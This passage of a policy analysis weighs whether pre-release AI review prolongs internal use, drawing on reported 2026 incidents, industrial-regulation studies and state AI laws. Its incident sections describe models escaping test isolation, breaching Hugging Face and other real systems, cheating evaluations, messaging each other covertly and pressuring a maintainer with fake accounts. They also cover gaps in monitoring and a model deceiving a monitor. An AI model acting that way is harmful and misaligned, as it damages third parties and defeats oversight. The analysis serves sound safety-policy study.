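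Reports to those agencies alone, though, would add little to the public record. The government has withheld the trusted-partner messages partly because, it says, they contain confidential commercial information, and it can withhold whatever else companies tell officials in confidence on the same ground. A published summary giving only the rough size of the internal-public gap and the number of days each review took would reveal few secrets and let outsiders see whether a queue was forming.

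Since the institute made its proposals, the White House has tried another voluntary approach. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a pact promising "robust internal controls" and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Auditors could examine internal use before a model is released and check the figures in a company's reports. But as of November, the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor whether the companies were keeping their promises, according to ABC News.

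## Incidents in 2026 involving models in testing and internal use

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's servers. By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed several other cases in which their models attacked or misused real systems. These cases are the best public evidence of what can go wrong inside an AI developer, but most of them happened during testing, whereas the worry about review requirements is that they will prolong everyday internal use. A case supports that worry only if a longer wait for release would have made it more likely, which isn't true of a badly configured test that the company would have run anyway.

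### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between July 11 and July 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into the systems that serve the site's users. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and reported the breach to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

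The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet. The agents reached the internet through flaws in an internal software service and searched Hugging Face for the test's answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. The agents also found a way to leave each other messages, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

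Most of the activity came from the research prototype, which only a few OpenAI staff used. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, without the safeguards in customers' versions. OpenAI had released Sol publicly on July 9, two days before the break-in. If the government hadn't asked for a limited release first, Sol would perhaps have been public from late June, but OpenAI could still have been testing it in July. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype. Review therefore probably made no difference to either model's part in the breach.

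Missed warnings made much more difference. In May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the internal software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its cyber tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

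Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's investigators didn't connect the breach to their own agents until July 20, after an alert about other activity. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, sources told reporters that OpenAI had failed to notice for a week, which fits OpenAI's dates.

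OpenAI paused the test and, by July 23, had reportedly shut down all work with the prototype's family of models. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On July 29 it found one more version running. The pause didn't cover OpenAI's other training, but for this model it was a much stronger measure than a hold on release, which would have changed nothing.

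OpenAI's later experiments support the view that models are more dangerous inside a company than when customers use them. When researchers gave a model the instructions and software that surround it in a public product, its tendency to break into infrastructure during the test fell by a factor of more than 100. But developers run models without these protections from the first tests onward, even after release. OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common during the training runs behind the prototype because some of it earned rewards, so the problem began before there was a finished model to submit for review.

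### Four Claude models on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on July 23 it stopped all its cyber tests. The next day it identified three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth case while gathering records for METR.

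All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside firm. The model had to break into a machine belonging to a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. In four separate runs it realized that the company was real and carried on. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
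- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.
- An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

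The earliest of the last three cases dates from April. Anthropic began notifying the affected organizations on July 27, and the two it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic regularly runs these tests before releasing models, so the versions involved were presumably unreleased. It would have run the tests no matter how soon it planned to release the models. A longer wait before release could have increased the risk by allowing more test runs, but only until someone noticed the open connection. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all four incidents.

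At first Anthropic considered the cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. But by September, after a fuller assessment, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

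In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30 percent of the time. Later versions of Mythos Preview also behaved better than early ones. However, an entirely new model can behave worse than an older one. Anthropic was more concerned about Mythos 5's conduct than about that of the older Opus 4.7.

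Anthropic's audits before release had found no sign of misbehavior this severe. The company had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Another month of the same audits would probably have found nothing more. A hold is more likely to be worthwhile if outside reviewers test something the developer hasn't thought of.

### An incident during a government's own test

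Britain's AI Security Institute found serious misbehavior in Mythos 5, but its test affected real people. The model went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs of a cyber exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards and deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

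The test took place in July, after Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to outside partners, so the model wasn't waiting for its first release when the incident occurred. The incident does show that reviewing models can itself create risk, which the argument about internal deployment leaves out. Reviewers must run a model without safeguards to learn what it can do, and a country that reviews more models will run more of these tests. The institute published a report on August 4 and no longer leaves internet access on by default.

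The way testers set up an exercise probably matters far more than how many weeks a model spends inside a company. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while the institute found actions outside the limits in about one in five. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic's covers several models and a narrower kind of behavior, but they differ by a factor of several thousand. By comparison, adding 30 days to a six-week internal-only period would increase exposure by about 70 percent, even if every week were equally dangerous.

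### Smaller cases and the Medicare breach

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, looked beyond cyber exercises. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data without the required token or fee, and got around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic informed the agencies and the White House, and judged the effects minimal.

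On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false police tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached one about the murder. It wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. The site marked the tip as spam, so detectives never received it.

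Anthropic's instructions barred logins, purchases and destructive actions but didn't forbid filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). Better instructions or a block on submitting forms might have stopped the model from submitting the tip. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Customers had been using Haiku 4.5 since 2025, so a longer wait for release can't have contributed to the incident.

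OpenAI's agents also turned a public German wiki into a message board during evaluations and used it to share tips on cheating, Fortune (2026) reported in September. As in the Hugging Face case, the agents were trying to raise their test scores, an incentive that faster release would not have removed.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". It is unclear whether the model was unreleased and whether OpenAI was training it, testing it or using it for work. The breach shows that an agent under a developer's control can affect a public service on another continent, but it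 is weak evidence on whether pre-release review makes such incidents more likely.

### Delays in finding and disclosing incidents

The victims often waited months to hear what had happened.

| Incident | When it happened | When the victim heard about the AI's role | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August or early September | 6 to 8 months |
| Earliest of the other three Claude break-ins | April | Late July or later | 3 months or more |
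| Medicare portal | June | September | 2 to 4 months |
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | 7 to 9 days |
| False police tip | July 18 | Around September | About 2 months |

All but one of these delays were longer than a 30-day US review. If officials had asked a developer partway through a review whether its model had caused any incidents, the developer might have honestly answered no. Likewise, an accident during the June hold on Anthropic's models might not have been discovered until autumn.

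Much of the delay came before the companies knew anything was wrong. Hugging Face was the exception, because it had noticed the intrusion on its own and could compare evidence with OpenAI. Incident-reporting rules, such as those in California and New York, can speed up disclosure only after someone discovers the incident. Earlier discovery requires better monitoring or a deliberate search.

One company's disclosure can still help others find their own incidents. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's announcement. Without that announcement, the open connection in the outside firm's exercises might have gone unnoticed for longer.

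Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, or records of what models did. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four break-ins and no other incidents as serious. This is fairly good evidence that such incidents were rare at Anthropic, though even a very low rate matters when a company runs models hundreds of millions of times.

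The first pass looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed damage that stayed within Anthropic's own systems, such as sabotaged safety research. No outside company would be affected by such damage and complain about it.

### Better monitoring

OpenAI had long monitored its internal coding agents by having automated systems read their written reasoning and actions. It paid less attention to training and evaluation, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running. If everyday internal work produces fewer known serious incidents than testing does, better monitoring may be part of the reason. Another may be that staff doing ordinary work don't usually tell a model to break into systems.

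METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal agent monitoring. OpenAI had already begun extending its monitoring after the July breach. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI announced that it now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error with rewards) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

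OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. The company calculated that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That calculation benefits from hindsight, because engineers improved the system after studying this case. OpenAI also received alerts in June and early July, so better detection would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

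Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic and moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April, according to Fortune (2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes further changes, including requirements that outside firms must meet before testing unreleased models without cyber safeguards. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on records of the first three break-ins, the live blocking tools reliably caught the behavior, but a separate set of monitors that check records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

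A company could adopt these measures before it first tests a new model and keep them for as long as anyone runs it, regardless of the release date. They would also make a long internal-only period less dangerous, whatever the cause.

### Incidents can cause delays

By September, both companies were giving some models to selected partners first, slowing other releases, and pausing some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Incidents can therefore delay releases. Governments may react similarly, and the European Commission has reportedly asked both companies how they contain models during tests.

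This makes the claim about review harder to test. If models with long internal-only periods had more incidents, the incidents could have caused the delays rather than resulted from them. To tell which, a researcher would need the date of each incident and the release date the company had planned before it happened.

None of the incidents above is known to have happened in everyday work while a government was still reviewing a model that its developer was ready to release. Such an incident would be the clearest evidence that a longer wait raised the risk. The incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview come closest, because staff were using an unreleased model for real work, but no government was holding up its release.

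### What employees fear

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites people familiar with the companies' debates, who said the newest unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

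One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", at which point many existing safety methods would stop working. Sources also said that the written reasoning of the most advanced models was becoming a less reliable guide to their behavior. If so, the monitoring that OpenAI extended after July could become less useful just as the company comes to depend on it more. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

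These accounts are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. The July breaches make the reports about containment easier to believe, although companies have since tightened their controls. The sources describe companies that have struggled to make their models safe enough to release, and they don't appear to blame government review for the danger.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said Anthropic's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. Anthropic might slow down or hold models back even if that hurt the company, the spokesperson said, pointing to its delay in pretraining.

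Anthropic's reply weakens the case for the proposal to keep future frontier models internal and offer outsiders only selected products built with them. That policy would reduce misuse by customers, but it would do much less about a model that its developer can't control. For example, a prototype that was never meant for release broke into Hugging Face's servers.

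## Evidence from drug approval and power plant rules

Governments have reviewed too few AI models for anyone to measure whether review prolongs internal use, but other industries have much longer records. Economists have spent more than 40 years studying rules that cover new cars and power plants but exempt old ones, and medical researchers have studied the effects of deadlines for drug reviewers.

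The rules for cars and power plants resemble pre-release review of AI because they restrict one option and leave a close substitute unrestricted. If owners responded by using the substitute more, AI developers might likewise use their models more internally.

### Why owners keep old equipment for longer

*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) surveys research on rules that set stricter standards for new equipment than for old. Such rules are popular with legislators because designing pollution controls into a new plant is usually cheaper than adding them to an old one, and because changing the rules after someone has built seems unfair. Owners of existing equipment can also organize against stricter standards, while most future buyers don't yet know they will be buyers. In the 1960s, California's car owners successfully fought a requirement to add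 pollution controls to their cars.

But a stricter standard makes replacements more expensive, so companies build fewer new plants. The price of the plants' output then rises, and old plants earn enough to be worth repairing for a few more years. If old plants are dirtier, total pollution can rise for a time.

A simplified version of Stavins's model gives a rough size for the effect. Suppose a machine's upkeep starts at zero and rises by c dollars every year, and ignore interest. Firms add machines until a new one only just earns back its price, M. Owners scrap a machine at age T, when a year's upkeep has risen to equal a year's revenue. Then:

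M = cT² / 2, so T = √(2M / c)

A machine's working life therefore rises with the square root of the price of a new machine. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) reports that a scrubber, which removes sulfur dioxide from a coal plant's exhaust, can cost 30 percent as much as the plant. If new plants need scrubbers and old ones don't, the formula implies that owners would keep a plant about 14 percent longer, or 34 years instead of 30.

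### New cars and old cars

The economist Howard Gruenspecht tested this idea in 1982 on the exhaust standards for cars built from 1981 on. According to Stavins, he used sales and scrapping data to estimate how strongly drivers respond to prices. He combined this with a separate estimate of how much the standards added to the cost of a new car, then calculated how many more old cars would stay on the road and what they would emit.

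Gruenspecht found that the standards reduced new-car sales by 2 to 5 percent over the first five years. The table gives his estimates of total emissions, compared with what cars would have emitted without the stricter standards.

| Pollutant | First four years | By 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | About 1% higher | 4.5% lower |
| Hydrocarbons | Up to 2% higher | 15% lower |
| Nitrogen oxides | Lower | Lower |

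These figures come from a model, not air measurements. If they are right, the standards slightly increased two of the three kinds of pollution for a few years, then reduced all three. Gruenspecht also calculated that paying owners $250 to scrap a 15-year-old car would have reduced pollution more than the standards did, because the payments would have directly targeted the cars that the standards exempted.

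Later work supports both the side effect and the long-run benefit. Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, estimated that when used cars rise in value by 10 percent, owners scrap about 7 percent fewer of them. In their model of fuel economy standards, the longer lives of used cars cancel 13 to 16 percent of the expected fuel savings. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, which covers half a century of American exhaust standards, reports that new vehicles' emissions per mile have fallen by more than 99 percent since 1967, mostly because of the standards. But older vehicles still produce most of the pollution, and the standards give owners no reason to scrap them.

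Evidence that pre-release review leads companies to use AI models internally for longer would not be enough to show that review is a bad policy, because a rule can push people towards what it exempts and still do much more good than harm.

### Old power plants

New Source Review, which Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1977, is closer to a review of AI models because a company needs a permit before it builds a large new source of pollution or makes a major modification to an old one. To get a permit, a new coal plant effectively had to have a scrubber. Existing plants were exempt unless their owners substantially modified them.

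Permits for new coal boilers took an average of 496 days between 2002 and 2014, according to figures cited in *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022). Legislators had expected the exemption for old plants to matter less over time as those plants retired at about 30 years old. But more than 40 percent of the coal boilers in use in 1977 were still running in 2018.

Coal plants might have lasted longer than expected even without an exemption, so researchers have tried to isolate its effect. In a 1993 study that Stavins describes, Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue found that regulation had raised the average age of power plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983. They mostly didn't find that the greater age significantly increased emissions. This may be because new coal plants stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so the old plants may have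 been no dirtier than their replacements.

The strongest evidence comes from *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), which compared exempt boilers with boilers that had to meet the federal rules, using new data on each state's own sulfur limits. It estimated that the exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent. That implies a yearly chance of about 1.6 percent instead of 4 percent. If those rates held for 20 years, 72 percent of exempt boilers would still be running, compared with 44 percent without the exemption.

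Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or 13 percent of the hours in a year. Scrubbers are expensive to run as well as to build, so a company with both kinds of plant can save money by running the old ones harder. The exemption therefore led companies to use old plants more intensively as well as keep them longer. These effects are separate, as are the duration and use claims about AI.

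### Upgrades that would end an exemption

In the late 1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) became stricter about which repairs counted as major modifications. In November 1999, the government sued seven utility companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work they had done on old plants, some of it 15 to 20 years earlier.

Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, examined whether the threat of losing the exemption made owners invest less in old coal plants. According to their 2006 draft, they compared plants with and without scrubbers, before and during the stricter enforcement of 1998 to 2002. Plants that already had scrubbers faced little risk from EPA enforcement, which made them a useful comparison group. The data covered nearly 900 generating units.

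They found that owners did invest less in the vulnerable plants, by 6.1 percent in one version of the draft's analysis. But they found no discernible effect on emissions, and the draft's estimates ruled out even a 1 percent loss of fuel efficiency. These results gave little support to the utilities' warning of serious damage to efficiency.

The 2006 draft called its evidence that the exemption kept plants open longer "intriguing, but not conclusive". Generating units in counties that failed the federal ozone standard were about three times as likely to retire as similar units elsewhere, even though replacements in those counties faced stricter requirements. Owners may have closed them for other reasons, such as pressure from state officials to clean up the local air. Owners were less likely to close these units when many other counties in the state also failed the standard, which would have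 made it harder to build a cheap replacement nearby. This fits the theory but is much weaker evidence than the 2025 estimates.

A dispute in Michigan shows how a review can discourage improvements. In 2000, Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a new design that would have made two units more reliable and fuel-efficient. An EPA official ruled the replacement a major modification. To avoid meeting the standards for new plants, the company eventually agreed not to run the plant harder than before the overhaul.

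An AI developer could face a similar choice if officials treated a substantial update to a public model as a new model. The developer might delay fixing a flaw to avoid another review, a worry annawang also had about waiting periods. The power plant studies make such delays more plausible, but they also suggest that postponing upgrades may do little measurable harm.

### What is different about an AI model

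An old power plant is more like the previous public model than like a new model used internally. When a review delays a new model, customers keep using the old one, just as households kept buying electricity from old plants. Meanwhile, the developer's staff use the new one. The studies therefore give more direct support to the idea that review widens the gap between internal and public models than to the idea that it increases internal use.

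A utility runs its old plants harder because its customers still need the electricity, but an AI developer can't replace lost sales by having its staff use a model more. The power plant studies also can't show how much computing power a hold on release would free for research.

The length of the effect also differs. Stavins expects the worst results where equipment lasts for decades, but developers replace AI models within months. A scrubber permanently adds to the cost of a plant, whereas a developer can release its model once a 30-day review ends. However, the review can take up a larger share of the product's life. A 30-day review is about 11 percent of the life of a model that staff use for 40 weeks, while a 496-day permit process is about 4.5 percent of a coal plant's expected 30-year life.

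New cars were also reliably cleaner than old ones, so keeping old cars on the road was bad for the air. New AI models aren't reliably safer than old ones, as Claude Mythos 5's behavior in cyber tests showed. When a new model is less safe, keeping the public on an older one could reduce harm, although it would also deny defenders a better tool.

The history of New Source Review is more directly relevant to whether a review of releases would later expand to internal use, a possibility that Lifland takes seriously. The exemption for old plants persisted, although legislators had expected it to fade away without further action. When the EPA tried to enforce the exemption's limits more strictly, the industry objected loudly, and by the end of 2002 the Bush administration had signaled that it would relax enforcement. AI developers that had organized their research around unreviewed internal use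 would probably defend it just as hard.

### Drug trials begin with a notice

American drug regulation covers the use of a drug before it is sold, as well as its sale. A company that wants to try a new drug on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its plan for the trial and the results of laboratory and animal tests. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The company must apply again before it can sell the drug, usually years later.

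Executive Order 14409 also allows 30 days, but before a model's release rather than before its first internal use. Under a rule like the one for drugs, Anthropic would have had to notify the government by January 25, 2026, to begin wide internal use of Mythos Preview on February 24. Such a rule could delay internal use and release equally, so it wouldn't necessarily lengthen the internal-only period.

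The January date would also have made review difficult. A drug company knows the drug's formula when it sends its notice, but Anthropic was still training Mythos Preview in February, so the version that staff first used might not have existed 30 days earlier. Officials would have had to review a plan for using a model whose abilities nobody yet knew.

A drug trial's plan also limits the danger by specifying the dose and the number of participants, who agree to take part. Ordinary internal use of AI lacks these limits, and nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

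The comparison is weakest on incentives. While a drug awaits approval, its maker pays for the trials, usually can't charge for the drug, and uses up part of the patent's life, so the company has no reason to keep a promising drug in trials longer than necessary. But an AI model can do valuable work as soon as staff have access to it, as Mythos Preview did. Ball and Patel disagree about whether such benefits will outweigh lost sales. Drug companies never face that tradeoff, so their behavior can't settle the disagreement.

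### Rules on possessing dangerous pathogens

Some American safety rules apply even earlier, and to organizations that never intend to sell anything. For example, Stix and colleagues explain in their survey of other dangerous industries that a laboratory must obtain a certificate from the Department of Health and Human Services before it can possess or use the Ebola virus. The laboratory has to submit plans for security, biosafety and accident response, and the Attorney General conducts a security risk assessment of it.

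A similar rule for AI would cover even models never meant for release, such as the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face. It would also address the theft of unreleased models.

But officials can put Ebola on a list because scientists already know what it does. Developers discover what a new model does during and after training, sometimes only once staff are using it, as with Mythos Preview. To decide which models needed a certificate, officials would therefore have to rely on rough predictors, such as the computing power used in training, or on tests of unfinished versions. Handling restrictions would also interrupt more work at an AI company, where staff may use the newest model for most tasks, than at a laboratory that keeps a virus in one secure room.

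### Deadlines and drug safety

Deadlines can keep a review from dragging on, and the FDA has long worked under them. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the agency promises to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within 10 months of an application, or within six months for priority drugs. The same report says that this schedule substantially shortened reviews, which averaged 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001.

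Faster reviews may have made some approvals less safe. In a 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs that received more time and scrutiny.

One explanation is that reviewers hurried to finish. Another is that difficult applications take longer, so the riskiest drugs tend to be approved near the deadline even if nobody hurries. The comparison with drugs that received more time counts against the second explanation, because the most difficult applications should have taken the longest. But the FDA disputed the study's data, and serious safety problems are uncommon among approved drugs, so a few errors could change the result considerably. The study is a reason to watch for rushed decisions, but AI regulators can't use it to estimate how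 much safety they would lose by setting a deadline.

Mistakes may be easier to reverse with some AI models than with drugs. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours, whereas a drug company can't undo the harm to patients who have already taken its drug. A developer can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, so a rushed review would be more dangerous for an open-weight release.

Missing a review deadline also has different consequences for drugs and AI models. If the FDA hasn't finished reviewing an application to sell a drug, the drug stays off the market and officials come under pressure to approve it, so an overworked reviewer might approve it too early. Under Executive Order 14409, the developer can release the model anyway, so if reviewers are overworked, the model might come out before they have reviewed it.

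## California and New York: reports on risks from internal use

The laws of California and New York require AI developers to report on the risks of internal use but, unlike the FDA's rules for drug trials, don't require notice before a developer's staff start using a new model. Kwon and Casper compared the two states' laws with the European Union's rules and a federal bill, and found the state laws the most explicit about internal use.

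Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version copies much of SB 53's wording. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

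### Separate triggers for release and internal use

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), as enacted, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, uses the same thresholds.

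Both laws require a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. The report must give the model's release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. An ordinary system card with this information is enough.

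Under this definition, a limited release counts as deployment if the partners use the model for real work, as Project Glasswing's partners did with Claude Mythos Preview. Access for government testers doesn't count. A review under Executive Order 14409 therefore wouldn't trigger the public report, and if the review delayed the release, it would delay the report too.

Other duties cover internal use, whether or not the developer releases the model. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it protects unreleased weights and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The developer must also send the state regular, confidential summaries of any assessment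 of catastrophic risk from internal use.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

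| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Summaries go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Schedule for summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the office agrees to |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
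| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | At least every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Neither law requires a developer to wait for permission. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither sets a minimum standard for the framework, so a company that writes a weak framework and follows it has complied.

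### An example: four months of use by all staff

Suppose a large developer has offices in both states. All its staff start using a new frontier model on February 1, 2027, but the company does not release it until June 1. The company sends its summaries at the end of each calendar quarter. On April 10, its engineers discover that the model has been deceiving a monitoring system during ordinary work, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

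| Date | What the company must do | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 1 | Publish its framework and register in New York | The public |
| February 1 | Follow its own rules on reviewing risk before extensive use | No one outside |
| March 31 | Send summaries of its internal-use risk assessments | Officials in both states |
| April 13 | Report the incident to New York | New York officials |
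| April 25 | Report the incident to California | California officials |
| June 1 | Publish the transparency report | The public |
| June 30 | Send the next summaries | Officials in both states |

Officials first hear about the model's risks 58 days after staff start using it, and only if the company has assessed them by then. The wait depends on when in the quarter staff start using the model, and averages about 45 days if that date is random. A six-week internal-only period like that of Mythos Preview would have a 46 percent chance (42 in 91) of including a filing date. In the other 54 percent of cases, outside partners would be using the model before officials received a scheduled summary that covered it. Adding a 30-day hold raises the chance of including a filing date to 79 percent, but only because the model stays internal for longer.

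The public learns nothing about this model until June, when the transparency report has to give the release date but not the date staff first used the model. A reader therefore couldn't calculate the four-month wait, and the claim that pre-release review lengthens internal deployment depends on that figure.

Officials see more, but the laws don't require the summaries to cover how many employees have access to the model, what it may do on company systems or how much computing power it uses. The company keeps the underlying test results and doesn't have to tell officials that a release is waiting for a federal review.

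A late change to California's bill replaced public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with confidential summaries, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the final bill. The same round of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York later made a similar cut, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

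Both states exempt the summaries and incident reports from public records requests. California can share incident reports with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report with anonymized information about incidents, but the report doesn't have to cover the summaries. New York's first annual report is due in 2028 and can include anything the state's office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. That office may also share the summaries with other government bodies, whereas the sharing provision in California's law mentions only incident and whistleblower reports.

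### Incidents that fall outside the definition

The April discovery in the example counts as a "critical safety incident" because the definition includes a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Many real incidents wouldn't count. A model's escape from control or the theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

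SB 53 didn't cover the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). No one was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake.

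OpenAI had opposed the law, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A lower threshold would be the most useful change for learning about internal use, because breaches like this one are much more common than catastrophes and officials could learn from them before anything worse happened.

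Employees are another possible source of information. California forbids developers from retaliating against staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. But the new protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents. An ordinary engineer who noticed a model misbehaving would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

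### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the rules they studied, starting with unclear scope. Neither state defines "extensively". The word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how many company systems it connects to or how much they rely on its work. In the example, use by all staff for four months counts as extensive on any reading. The research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face is harder to classify, because only a few OpenAI staff used it.

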